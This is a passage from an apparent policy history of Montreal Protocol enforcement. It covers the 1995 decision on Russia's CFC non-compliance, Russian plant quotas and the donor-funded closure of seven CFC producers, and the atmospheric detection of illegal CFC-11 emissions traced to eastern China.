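The seventh set a deadline of the end of January 1996, so that the committee could examine the answers in the first quarter. The committee had good reason to press for them, because Russia's November report gave its planned production for 1996 to 2000 but the Secretariat could not tell how much was for export.

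Russia had accepted these seven paragraphs in the committee. It rejected the last two, on trade and aid.

The eighth paragraph allowed Russia to export controlled substances to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the association of former Soviet republics, "including Belarus and Ukraine". In return, Russia had to ensure that nobody re-exported them from the CIS to any other party. The experts had warned that a complete ban on sales within the region could push buyers to the black market or encourage producers in countries outside the treaty, such as Tajikistan, to restart idle plants.

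The ninth paragraph recommended that funders consider helping Russia, on several conditions. Funders had to consult the treaty's secretariats and the committee. Russia had to report every year on its progress, its recycling plants and its trade with CIS members and developing countries, early enough for the committee to review the report. If questions arose about the reports or Russia's actions, payment would be "contingent on the settlement of those problems with the Implementation Committee".

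That last condition let the committee delay Russia's funding. According to UNEP, a GEF official had already told the committee that the facility was waiting for the committee's advice on Russia's submissions before going ahead with a project there.

### Were other exports banned?

The eighth paragraph states which exports Russia may make, without saying which are forbidden. One might infer that if Russia needed permission to sell to Belarus, it could not sell to Germany. Russia's delegation read the paragraph that way and called it a sanction. Werksman says a ban on sales to industrialised countries outside the CIS is only "implied".

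Schally described the same paragraph as an exemption, and there is a good case for that reading too. From January 1996, Russia could not lawfully make new CFCs for other industrialised countries, including Belarus, unless the parties had approved an essential use. Permission to supply Belarus therefore went beyond what the treaty allowed.

The difference matters most for recycled material, which did not count as production and which parties could normally sell to one another. Russia hoped to earn hard currency by recovering and exporting used chemicals. It could keep selling them to Western buyers under the exemption reading, but not under the sanction reading.

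The decisions on Belarus and Ukraine are much clearer. In UNEP's *Decision VII/17*, Belarus agreed not to export any new, recycled or recovered controlled substance to industrialised parties outside the CIS, and the parties added that those countries "shall not import" such substances from Belarus. UNEP's *Decision VII/19* repeats the ban for Ukraine. Both countries had almost nothing of their own to export, while Russia, which had the factories, faced no such explicit ban. The bans were still useful because a trader could otherwise have sent Russian CFCs west through either country.

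Direct sales from Russia to developing countries almost certainly remained legal. The eighth paragraph does not mention them, and the ninth required Russia to report them so that the parties could check whether it was exceeding the basic domestic needs allowance. The parties would have had little reason to ask for that check if they had banned the sales.

### The developing countries' amendment

Part of the confusion began on 7 December 1995, the last day of the Vienna meeting. The Philippines, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and for China, proposed changes to the trade and aid paragraphs. Malaysia explained that the bloc wanted to stop anyone from re-exporting chemicals that Russia had made for export. Mauritius, Colombia, Venezuela and the United States supported the changes.

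Werksman and Victor also see a commercial motive. Some developing countries made CFCs and competed with Russia for customers in other developing countries. According to Werksman, several delegations wanted to shut Russia out of that market completely. Technical experts had told the same meeting that world production capacity far exceeded developing countries' needs, so one supplier's sales were likely to come at another's expense.

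Rivalry probably doesn't explain all the support. Most members of the bloc bought CFCs rather than making them, and the experts had warned that limits on where countries could buy would reduce competition and could cause shortages. Re-exported Russian gas also contributed to the United States' smuggling problem. The final text suits these governments better than it suits Russia's competitors, since it restricts re-exports but not direct sales to developing countries.

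The bloc wanted the same changes for Belarus and Ukraine, but the meeting had adopted the decisions on those two countries the day before. Several small delegations complained that they had been in other negotiations at the time. The president ruled that only the Russian decision was still open, so Mauritius proposed naming Belarus and Ukraine in that one. This made Russia responsible for preventing resale by two independent countries. Werksman observes that Russia could have objected that this was beyond its territorial control.

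### Adoption over Russia's objection

Russia asked the meeting to replace the trade paragraph, delete the aid paragraph and put its proposal to a vote. It argued that it had met its obligations for five years and did not deserve punishment. It also complained that the parties were choosing the harshest measure on the indicative list without first trying assistance or a caution.

The list does not require governments to use the measures in that order, and the parties recommended assistance in the same decision. Werksman raises a better objection on Russia's behalf, that the parties were acting before any breach had occurred. The deadline was still more than three weeks away. The decision also covered every substance under the Protocol, including some added by the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment, which Russia had not ratified.

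The meeting never held the vote. Brazil asked about the procedure, and the Secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt a decision by consensus and record the objection in the report. Australia strongly supported this. The president then declared the decision adopted "by consensus", and Russia protested that the parties had in effect revised the treaty.

Werksman calls the rule "consensus minus one" and finds only one earlier use of it. In 1994 the parties gave the Multilateral Fund legal personality although Japan had reserved its position for reasons of domestic law. Using the rule against a country accused of failing its obligations was a much bigger step. If the decision had needed Russia's agreement, Russia could have vetoed any measure against itself. The GATT, the main world trade agreement of the time, had that problem for decades, because a country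 that lost a dispute could block the ruling.

A vote would probably have gone against Russia too, since no other government recorded an objection. Deciding without a vote spared Russia's neighbours from having to choose a side in public, but a country cannot be overruled this way if even one ally is willing to object.

Russia warned that it would study the consequences and reconsider how it implemented the Protocol. It could have given notice and withdrawn, but it stayed. As a non-member, it would have lost its legal export markets among the parties, and probably GEF funding as well.

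### Did the export limits have any force?

Werksman doubted in 1996 that the parties had imposed a ban at all, and thought Russia's reaction was out of proportion to the trade it stood to lose. Any ban had to rest on the power to suspend a party's rights, which the decision does not mention. Using that power would mean treating Russia as a non-member for certain exports.

Victor puts more weight on the importing countries. Russian export controls were lax, so an order to Russia might achieve little by itself, but the decision gave other governments a justification for refusing Russian goods. Russia was not a member of the World Trade Organization, so it could not challenge those refusals there.

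Russia acted as though the limits applied. In February 1996 its environment minister told the Secretariat about new export restrictions and plans to use licences to stop re-exports from the CIS. UNEP's *Decision IX/31* records that from July 1996 Russia exported controlled substances, whether new, used or recycled, only to developing countries and CIS members. This settled the main ambiguity in practice, because sales to Western countries stopped, at least officially, while direct sales to developing countries continued.

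The rule's wording closely follows the 1995 decision and even names Belarus and Ukraine, so the decision very likely shaped the rule. It is less clear whether the trade paragraph alone would have persuaded Russia to act. The Russian government had promised border controls in May 1995, before anyone proposed the paragraph, and by 1996 its aid depended on satisfying the committee. Werksman expected the benefits of GEF investment to outweigh the cost of the trade limits.

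Russia could obey the July rule in full without closing the diversion route through Miami, because it could still legally sell CFCs to Latin America. In January 1997, six months after the rule took effect, American officials still named Russia among the main sources of smuggled CFCs, although some of that gas may have left Russia before the rule took effect.

The World Bank's representative had foreseen the difficulty in November 1995. Russian consumption was already falling, so exports were the main concern. The representative argued that Russia could control its exports only once it controlled production.

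### The findings for 1996 and 1997

In March 1996 the committee recognised that Russia was now out of compliance but said it had taken important steps. It encouraged the GEF to speed up projects awaiting approval, but made future ones depend on further answers from Russia. The GEF's governing council then approved more funding on condition that the Secretariat confirmed it had received satisfactory replies.

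The parties made the formal finding late that year. UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* states that Russia was in non-compliance in 1996 and keeps Russia's aid conditional on settling any problems with the committee. The parties also told Russia to use its recycling plants as much as possible and make correspondingly fewer new CFCs. The Secretariat had suggested this a year earlier, after the Russian delegate said that every production site could also recycle.

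Russia also promised to report details of its 1996 trade by February 1997, including the supplier, the recipient, the conditions of delivery, and whether the chemicals were new or recycled. This was far more than the treaty required of other countries.

Russia supplied the details, and some of its trading partners clarified their side of the transactions. The figures showed that Russia had sold new and reclaimed substances to developing and other countries in 1996, though the parties described the quantities as small. The figures could not include smugglers' undeclared exports.

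In 1997 the parties confirmed Russia's breach for 1996 and expected another for 1997. They recommended that funders, particularly the GEF, continue to look favourably on projects to end both production and consumption in Russia, but they did not repeat the sentence that made aid conditional on settling problems with the committee.

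## Factory quotas and paid closure in Russia, 1996–2000

In 1996, alongside its new export limits, the Russian government began setting a yearly quota for each CFC plant. This makes Russia the closest precedent in the CFC record for a quota on chip fabs. The quotas did not end production, which stopped in December 2000, months late, after foreign donors had offered the seven producers money to disable their plants permanently.

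### Quotas for each plant

Russia's environmental regulator, which became the State Committee for Environmental Protection in August 1996, gave every plant a quota for each chemical it made. The quotas were to shrink every year until production ended in 2000. Most of the output was CFC-11 and CFC-12, and four plants made all of it. The table gives their figures in tonnes, from the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999). The companies gave the Bank the 1998 output figures, which are unofficial.

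| Plant | Yearly capacity | 1997 quota | 1997 output | 1998 quota | 1998 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen, Perm | 30,000 | 7,000 | 2,945 | 3,500 | 3,070 |
| Kaustik, Volgograd | 30,000 | 4,000 | 4,300 | 3,000 | 2,870 |
| Chimprom, Volgograd | 24,000 | 5,000 | 7,023 | 3,100 | 5,974 |
| Altaichimprom, Slavgorod | 30,000 | 1,000 | 384 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 114,000 | 17,000 | 14,652 | 9,900 | 11,914 |

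Chimprom exceeded its quota by 40 per cent in 1997 and by 93 per cent in 1998. Halogen used less than half of its quota in 1997, so the four plants stayed within their combined quota that year. In 1998 they exceeded it by about 2,000 tonnes, or a fifth.

Oberthür, in *Study of Impacts of GEF Activities on Phase-Out of Ozone Depleting Substances*, an evaluation for the GEF, writes that Russian production stayed below the quotas. The Bank's figures support this for the national totals in 1996 and 1997, but not for 1998, when they show that Russia made 12,464 tonnes of all controlled substances against quotas of 12,070. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since another part of the Bank's report puts 1997 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 14,286 tonnes, 366 less than the total for the four plants.

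The first year's quotas were too high to restrain any plant. The regulator allowed 35,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1996, slightly less than the 37,256 tonnes that the plants had made in 1995. Output in 1996 fell to 15,862 tonnes, less than half the limit. The quotas followed the collapsing market down and did not require the industry as a whole to make less than it wanted to until 1998.

By then the plants could easily exceed their quotas, because they still had most of their Soviet-era equipment. In 1998 the four plants used about a tenth of their combined capacity, and any one of them could have produced that year's entire output.

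### The special-permit reserve

Chimprom's overruns were legal. Besides the ordinary quotas, the committee kept a reserve from which it could issue special permits for exports or emergency domestic needs. According to a footnote to the plant profiles, the committee made a special decision to let Chimprom and Kaustik draw on this reserve in 1997 to produce their extra CFCs for domestic needs.

The table shows how much production the two parts of the system allowed, in tonnes of all controlled substances.

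| Year | Ordinary quotas | Reserve | Total allowed | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 53,930 | 6,782 | 60,712 | 18,150 |
| 1997 | 21,002 | 14,176 | 35,178 | 15,181 |
| 1998 | 12,070 | 15,920 | 27,990 | 12,464 |

Between 1996 and 1998 the ordinary quotas fell by 78 per cent, but the total the committee could allow fell by only 54 per cent, because the reserve more than doubled. In 1998 the reserve was larger than all the ordinary quotas combined, and the committee could have legalised more than twice what the plants made.

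Exports do not explain a reserve of that size. Permitted exports in 1998 were 1,038 tonnes, about 7 per cent of the reserve. Chimprom alone exceeded its quota that year by 2,874 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Even if all the exports had come from this excess, more than 1,800 tonnes would have been left for the Russian market or for stock.

The Russian market may not have needed so much. The World Bank put 1998 production for domestic use at 10,383 tonnes and domestic consumption at about 7,100. Some of the difference probably went into storage. The consumption figure was also uncertain, since it included a "very approximate" 3,000 tonnes for refrigerator repair. But the gap of more than 3,000 tonnes was large enough to include a good deal of smuggled CFCs.

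An emergency reserve was reasonable because hospitals and food stores depended on old refrigerators. The problem was that the committee that enforced the quotas also decided on the exceptions. In 1998 the reserve was large enough for the committee to permit any excess, so it did not have to find any plant in breach.

Russia's export permits also could not show where a cargo ended up. Russia exported 3,954 tonnes in 1997. About 42 per cent went to former Soviet republics and 13 per cent directly to developing countries. The remaining 45 per cent, nearly 1,800 tonnes, was shipped as transit cargo through richer countries, with written assurances from those countries that the goods would go on to the developing world. The Russian government argued that its tight export controls addressed foreign concerns about illegal supplies, but smugglers had used similar paperwork to divert Russian CFCs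 in Miami.

### The GEF's three tranches

The first foreign money went to factories that used CFCs, not to the factories that made them. In 1996 the GEF set aside $60 million for Russia, which the World Bank would pay out in three tranches. Oberthür explains that the GEF required a country to have the Implementation Committee's approval and to have ratified the London Amendment.

The original first tranche was $8.6 million for two factories. One of them, Birusa in Krasnoyarsk, had been Russia's largest maker of household refrigerators but had effectively stopped production in 1996. The Bank postponed Birusa's grant until the company could show that it was financially viable, and later dropped the grant. The other factory, an aerosol maker called Arnest, received $5.65 million towards replacing CFC propellants with hydrocarbons. It had to destroy its old filling lines, and in January 1999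 Russian officials confirmed that it had done so and had stopped using CFCs.

The GEF endorsed the second tranche, $26.2 million for four factories, in January 1998. A company had to obtain environmental approvals and, in most cases, prove that it could pay its own share of the cost. Sibiar, an aerosol maker in Novosibirsk, could not do this at first. The Bank reduced the project to about two-thirds of its planned size and insisted on checking the company's finances again before each major purchase.

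Chimprom was also among the four. In October 1998 it signed a $5.1 million grant agreement to convert its aerosol lines. Its CFC plant made almost twice its quota that year. The conditions the World Bank lists for the grant cover site works, design and environmental approvals, but not the quota.

The GEF's council approved the third tranche, worth $31.3 million, in May 1999. About $14 million was for thirteen more factories and repair companies, each of which had to pass a financial appraisal and an independent technical review. Another $5.8 million was for small users, and the Bank proposed to review the unspent part if companies had not taken up at least half of the money by the end of 2000. The tranche also included money for halon recycling and technical advice, and $8.5 million for closing the plants that made CFCs.

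The GEF had originally planned nothing for producers. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), that had to change because factories that used CFCs had little reason to convert while Russian CFCs were cheap, and their purchases gave producers good reason to continue. Buyers in neighbouring countries had access to the same cheap supply. Converting factories one at a time reduced demand, but the remaining buyers could still get as much as they wanted.

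### Paying seven companies to close

The Special Initiative was a World Bank programme, funded by donor governments and the GEF, that paid Russia's seven producers to close their plants permanently. The Bank began looking for money in 1996. By October 1998, ten governments had pledged $19 million, including $6 million from the United States and $3.4 million from Britain. The GEF added $8.5 million, which met the $27 million target and left a small cushion in case exchange rates moved. Several donors would pay only if the GEF did.

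The seven companies were to share $24.7 million of this. The rest was for technical advice, inspections and administration. Besides the four plants in the first table, the group included a chemical works at Kirovo-Chepetsk that made CFC-113, and two small producers. Halogen was added late. Leaving it out would have defeated the purpose, because it could make more than twice what all of Russia produced in 1998.

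Donors, companies and the Russian government settled the terms at a meeting in Moscow in October 1998. They replaced an earlier plan for three payments with a schedule of two:

- **30 per cent**, or about $7.4 million, once all seven companies had signed their agreements and the World Bank had accepted them
- **70 per cent**, or about $17.3 million, once independent inspectors had verified that all seven had permanently closed.

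Suppose one company's share was $4 million. It would receive $1.2 million once all seven companies had signed, and the remaining $2.8 million once all seven had passed inspection. If it dismantled its plant promptly but another company delayed, it would have to wait for the second payment. Each company therefore had a reason to press the others, and none could profit by taking the first payment and then supplying its former competitors' customers.

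The arrangement also let any one factory block payment to the others. The test factory at Redkino could make only 200 tonnes a year of CFC-13, a minor refrigerant, but it could hold up payment to plants a hundred times larger. Partly for that reason, the government promised to use its legal powers to shut any company that refused to close.

A company that failed to close, or that restarted production, would have to return its grant. The Russian government agreed to repay what the Bank had disbursed if any of the seven failed to close, or if anyone else in Russia produced the chemicals. The government thus had a financial reason to look for secret production at companies that had received nothing from the programme.

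Russia also had to change its law before it could receive the money. The government adopted Resolution 490 on 5 May 1999. From July 2000, the resolution prohibited new plants and allowed production only as feedstock or for essential uses that the treaty permitted. A second resolution was supposed to ban new consumption, imports and exports. Russia also agreed that after closure it would give up its right to make CFCs for developing countries, a right that other industrialised countries still had under the basic domestic needs allowance. That made inspection simpler, because a plant could no longer justify new CFC-12 by saying that it was for a developing country.

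The Russian committee proposed to divide the money according to each plant's capacity, closure plan and current output. Paying for capacity did little harm, since the companies already had it. But the output criterion rewarded any company that raised production before the shares were fixed, which may have worked against the rest of the design.

### How inspectors were to tell that a plant was closed

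A chemical plant can stop and start again, so an inspector who sees idle machinery on one day learns little. The agreed procedure began before closure, with a detailed description of each plant. The company had to list its main equipment, including any that was idle but intact, with dimensions, capacity and any serial numbers. It also had to declare its spare parts, stocks, raw materials and their sources, and its output for every year since 1990.

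The company then had to say whether it would destroy each critical item, store it, use it for another product, or disable it and leave it in place. The closure plan became part of the company's grant agreement, so a company that departed from the plan risked losing the grant money.

The procedure then required inspectors to look for raw materials, including in tank cars and lorries on the site. Producers make CFC-11 and CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, and each tonne of CFC-12 requires at least 1.27 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and about a third of a tonne of hydrogen fluoride. A plant that could not account for 1,270 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride received since its supposed closure might therefore have made up to 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12.

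Finding hydrogen fluoride or carbon tetrachloride at these plants would prove little about CFC production, however. Halogen manufactured hydrogen fluoride and fluorine-based plastics. Chimprom had a quota to produce carbon tetrachloride, and Russia was going to continue making it as feedstock. Inspectors therefore had to check whether the quantities of raw materials received were consistent with production records and shipments.

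They would also sample storage tanks and check whether the vapour pressure matched the declared contents, which would expose CFC-12 stored under another name. Where the company had blocked a pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the pipe's end, they had to check that nobody had removed the flange. They would visit the sites where the company had disposed of its equipment and look for signs of recent changes where the production line had stood.

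Inspectors would also interview staff in production, purchasing, shipping and accounts. To hide a production run, a manager would need all four departments to keep their stories and books consistent.

An international consulting firm was to do the work and report to a review group made up of a chair and three experts whom the donors had selected. The World Bank could not release the 70 per cent until the group had cleared the firm's reports on all seven plants. Unannounced visits would follow. The firm would monitor the plants for the first year after the final payment, and the Bank would then hire its own consultants to monitor them for four more years.

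The inspectors were not fully independent. Until the Bank took over, the consultants worked under contract to an office of the Russian environmental committee, which wanted the programme to succeed. Companies saw draft reports in advance and could check the experts' CVs for commercial conflicts of interest, a fair precaution for firms worried about competitors. The main safeguard was the Bank's right to reject a report, but neither that nor the other checks would have found an undeclared plant.

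### Two missed targets

In 1998 the Meeting of the Parties set Russia interim targets, which limited it to 6,280 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 960 of halons in 1999 and required production to stop in June 2000. Production instead doubled in the last two years before closure, from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's 2004 report.

Part of the increase was deliberate. For 1999, the Russian committee added a quota of 10,430 tonnes so that plants could stockpile CFCs for refrigerator repair and other uses after closure. Oberthür reports that this quota and the ordinary one covered both 1999 and 2000. Together with the full special-permit reserve for 1999, the two quotas allowed about 26,000 tonnes, but the plants made almost 48,000 weighted tonnes in those two years. Unless the committee issued large new permits for 2000, production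 far exceeded even these generous limits.

Some of the extra gas probably went to customers whose business was recovering. The rouble lost more than two-thirds of its value against the dollar in 1998, which made imports expensive and helped Russian manufacturers. The aerosol makers Sibiar and Harmonia together used 2,225 tonnes of CFCs in 1998 and 3,978 tonnes in their last year before conversion. Producers may also have raised output to claim a larger share of the closure money, although the shares should have been settled by the middle of 1999, before most of the increase.

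These explanations do not account for most of the output in 2000. The Bank had forecast that Russia would use 4,570 tonnes that year, and the government said it had stopped imports and exports from 1 March. If the forecast was roughly right, more than 20,000 tonnes should have gone into storage, enough to supply the expected demand for eight years or more. Yet in 2004 the Bank expected the remaining stocks to be gone by the end of 2005. Russian companies may have used far more than the Bank thought, or traders may have exported some of the gas illegally. The production figure could also be wrong.

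Production stopped on 20 December 2000, according to the Russian letters cited in UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*. That was almost six months after the date in Resolution 490. Production may have been legal for part of that time, because the government had approved a revised plan in December 1999. The companies had permanently disabled their plants by June 2001, and the World Bank formally verified the closures in July 2002.

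The parties reacted mildly. They found that Russia had missed its production and consumption targets in 1999 and 2000, and in the same decision noted the closure "with appreciation". They also recommended that Russia continue the phase-out with international help. They did not suspend any of its treaty rights for the missed targets. The plants had already closed by the time the parties met in 2001, so a penalty would have achieved little.

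### Why production fell, and why it ended

Most of the fall in Russian production came from the economic collapse. Russia made 118,000 tonnes of controlled substances in 1990, not counting feedstock. Output had fallen to 66,515 tonnes by 1992, before any aid had arrived, and then fell to 44,865 tonnes in 1995 and 18,150 in 1996. The GEF grant agreement dates from September 1996, and Arnest, the first factory to convert with its money, stopped using CFCs in mid-1998. About 95 per cent of the fall between 1990 and 1998 therefore happened before the grants had converted any factory.

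Much of this decline happened because the factories that bought CFCs were producing less. Russia's refrigerator factories made 3.5 million units in 1993 and fewer than 1.2 million in 1996. Other customers switched by choice, including a large aerosol plant in Kazan that had converted to hydrocarbons by 1994. The World Bank concluded in 1999 that the decline was "predominately" due to falling industrial production and the restructuring of the industries that used CFCs. Oberthür agrees that economic change caused part of the reductions in the former communist countries but does not think the available data are sufficient to say how much.

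The plant quotas did very little to reduce production before 1998, since output was far below them. Treaty pressure may have done more. Production fell by 60 per cent in 1996, the year of the treaty ban and of Russia's new export limits. Exports fell from about 48,000 tonnes in 1990, or 41 per cent of production, to under 4,000 by 1997. Some of that decline was surely due to the treaty, because Western buyers could no longer legally import new CFCs. But Russia's neighbours were going through the same economic collapse and were also buying less.

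The grants to users are more likely to have reduced demand in the later years. By the World Bank's count, the factories it helped were using 8,968 weighted tonnes a year just before they converted. Some of that demand would have disappeared anyway as weak companies failed. Chimprom's aerosol business, for example, used 1,769 tonnes a year when the Bank appraised it, but the last-year cost figures imply that it used only about 800 by the time it converted. Demand from the stronger companies would probably have lasted, and Sibiar and Harmonia were using more each year until their new lines were ready.

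The evidence that the closure money mattered comes from 1998 to 2000. Output had fallen in the early 1990s, but the factories remained, and production doubled once conditions improved, despite a treaty ban, plant quotas and yearly reports to the Implementation Committee. The plants apparently also kept running after the date of the national ban. They closed when most of $24.7 million in funding depended on it, and their equipment was out of use within months.

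The sum was small, about 85 cents for each kilogram of CFCs that the plants made in 2000. At $2 a kilogram, the Chinese price in the 1990s, that year's output would have sold for about $58 million. A company that expected to sell CFCs for another ten years would hardly have closed for so little. These companies expected a ban, had lost their legal exports and knew that their biggest customers were converting away from CFCs. The payment was probably enough because they had so little future business to give up, and the same offer might have failed in 1992.

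The closure programme's main contribution was to remove the option of restarting production. Without it, the plants might still have stopped within a few years as their customers disappeared, but about 140,000 tonnes of yearly capacity would have remained. That was nearly half of all capacity outside the industrialised countries that were complying with the treaty.

None of the evaluations is a fully independent test of these claims. A former consultant on the project was lead author of the Bank's 2004 report, and the project's manager at the time was a co-author. The report calls the closure programme probably the cheapest of its kind, at 90 cents a kilogram, but that figure is the cost divided by the unusually high output of 2000. Dividing by the output of 1998 gives about $1.85. Ranja's review for the GEF's own evaluation office, *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4*, also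 found the outcome satisfactory. However, it relies largely on the Bank's report, which it criticises for merging the three tranches so that the third cannot be judged separately. Oberthür's study used official data that the governments had endorsed, and it appeared before production surged.

The evaluations also record failures. Altaivitaminy, an aerosol maker in Siberia, accepted new equipment from the GEF but continued to fill its medical sprays with CFCs. By 2004 the money had been spent, and the Bank could only argue that Russia should pay part of it back. The 70 per cent rule protected the closure programme from this problem, because a producer that kept running would not have received most of its grant.

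Government support for the work faded soon after the plants closed. Ministries reorganised repeatedly, the commission that had coordinated ozone policy stopped functioning, and about $7.7 million of the GEF's money went unspent, mainly because officials delayed decisions. The World Bank rated Russia's overall performance unsatisfactory. Its inspectors nonetheless found all seven plants still closed in July 2004. A government that had lost interest might well have stopped enforcing a quota, but a company would have had to rebuild these plants to restart them.

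## The undeclared CFC-11 production traced to eastern China

The inspectors who checked that Russia's seven plants stayed closed knew where to go, but nobody had a list of the factories that began making CFC-11 in the early 2010s, after the last legal deadline for developing countries had passed. These factories probably made more each year than all of Russia's plants made in 1995. Scientists detected the gas in the air about five years after emissions began to rise.

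### What the air measurements showed

CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for more than fifty years on average, and scientists know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it. If they also measure how the amount in the air is changing, they can work out how much is entering it:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

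Annual emissions can be roughly estimated as the amount of CFC-11 that breaks down in a year minus the fall in the atmospheric total. One part per trillion is about 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11, so at 250 parts per trillion, about the average for 2002 to 2012, the atmosphere held 6 million tonnes. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total fell by only 50,000 tonnes a year, which implies emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year. By 2016 the concentration was about 232 parts per trillion, and about 97,000 tonnes broke down each year, but the total fell by only 24,000. That implies emissions of about 73,000 tonnes a year. Using fuller models, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000.

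Some emissions were normal, because old insulating foam still held more than a million tonnes of CFC-11 and leaked it slowly. But these emissions should have been falling. Old foam alone could explain the measurements only if the share of its CFC-11 that escaped each year had doubled in fifteen years. Demolition of old buildings was an unlikely cause, because it should have raised emissions first in the countries that used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s. The United States was one of them, and its emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

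Unusual weather was harder to rule out. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in the circulation there can also slow the decline in its concentration. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather of those years, they found they might have overestimated the rise in emissions by as much as half.

Two other measurements made it very unlikely that weather explained everything. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced. The Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. Two industrial chemicals common in that region's pollution had risen and fallen together there each autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting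 it.

### Tracing the gas to Shandong and Hebei

The Hawaiian data pointed to eastern Asia but not to a country. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published a closer study, summarised in UNEP's *Annex II*. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. A plume of polluted air shows up at a station as a spike above the background level measured in clean air. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers then used weather data to simulate the plumes' paths. They could estimate how much gas each area had released from these paths and the size of the spikes.

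CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers found no significant increase in the other regions that monitoring stations covered adequately.

The unexplained share of the rise is very uncertain. The treaty's scientific panel attributed 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, or anywhere from a fifth to all of it (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). If weather accounted for half of the apparent global rise, the true rise was about 6,500 tonnes a year, and eastern China could account for all of it. If weather had no effect, about 6,000 tonnes a year came from somewhere else. The rest of China is one possibility, since the two stations mainly detect emissions from the east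 of the country. Few parts of the world have stations close enough for this kind of study.

When emissions fell in 2019, eastern China again accounted for about 60 per cent of the change, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The unexplained emissions therefore seem to have risen and fallen at about the same time as the Chinese ones. An unrelated source would be unlikely to match that timing, but the uncertainties are too wide to rule one out.

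### Why foam makers went back to a banned chemical

In June 2018, a month after the first study appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, gave the Chinese authorities the names of companies it suspected. It published its findings in July. According to Global Insulation, EIA had contacted 25 makers of foam or its ingredients, and 18 of them were using CFC-11. Those 18 were spread over ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) describes the practice as common across the industry.

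The companies made rigid polyurethane foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. Manufacturers make it by mixing two liquids, one of which, the "white agent", contains a blowing agent that forms the bubbles. CFC-11 does this well, but Chinese companies were supposed to have replaced it with HCFC-141b, which does less harm to ozone. China had to start cutting HCFC-141b too in 2013. Yang (2024) recounts in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* the EIA's theory that these cuts, together with stricter fire and energy standards for buildings, pushed up the price of HCFC-141b. The treaty's technical panel also thought that price and scarcity could have driven companies back to CFC-11, and noted that switching back was technically easy.

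Companies saved little by using CFC-11 instead of HCFC-141b. One company representative told the EIA that HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. That is about 7 cents a pound, whereas an American smuggler in early 1997 could make $11 a pound or more before expenses. Several companies also said that CFC-11 made better foam. Even so, a saving that small would hardly tempt a company that expected to be caught. Fines ranged from 5,000 yuan, the saving on five tonnes, to 1 million yuan.

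The companies had reason to think they would not be caught. One representative said that local officials called before a municipal inspection to tell the company to shut the factory, and that the workers then hid together. Another factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show". Sellers would not say exactly where their CFC-11 came from, but one described "guerilla tactics" by producers who moved often to avoid inspectors. One seller claimed that nobody could test for CFC-11 once it was mixed into white agent, and that it could then be exported without a licence. Another company said it could label such exports as HCFC-141b.

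Dealers trying to win a customer may exaggerate, and the 25 companies were not a random sample. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples some of them supplied, so at least part of what they said was true. From the companies' accounts, the EIA estimated that China was emitting 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year. That falls within the atmospheric study's range of 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes, but the EIA already knew that range when it made its estimate.

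### How much the hidden factories made

Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so production must have been much larger than emissions. The technical panel estimated that the unexpected emissions from 2013 to 2017 required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year. This estimate is global and depends on uncertain assumptions about how much the older foam was leaking.

The panel examined 22 ways of making CFC-11 and thought two most likely. One was large-scale production in existing plants built for HCFC-22 or HFC-32, many of which had spare capacity after 2012. The other was production in very small plants that could make 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year of low-grade CFC-11, good enough for foam. Supplying the estimated total would take 20 to 35 of these small plants, each making 2,000 tonnes a year, so the panel doubted that they had produced all of it.

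The Chinese authorities found three small illegal factories. Yang infers from this that there was no widespread return to CFC production. But three small factories are hard to reconcile with the panel's estimate. Either inspectors missed dozens of small plants, or a larger chemical company was making CFC-11 undetected, or the estimate is much too high.

### What China said and did

At a meeting in Vienna in July 2018, China's delegation praised the atmospheric study and denounced the EIA's report as "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources. Of the 19 companies the EIA had named, investigators had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one, and were still investigating the other nine. China also suggested that scientists tell governments about their findings informally before publishing, so that enforcement could start sooner.

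China's tone had changed by November. According to Yang, it told the annual Meeting of the Parties that its monitoring system for ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak", and did not use the remaining scientific uncertainty as an excuse. In September 2019 it invited the EIA to an official event for International Ozone Day.

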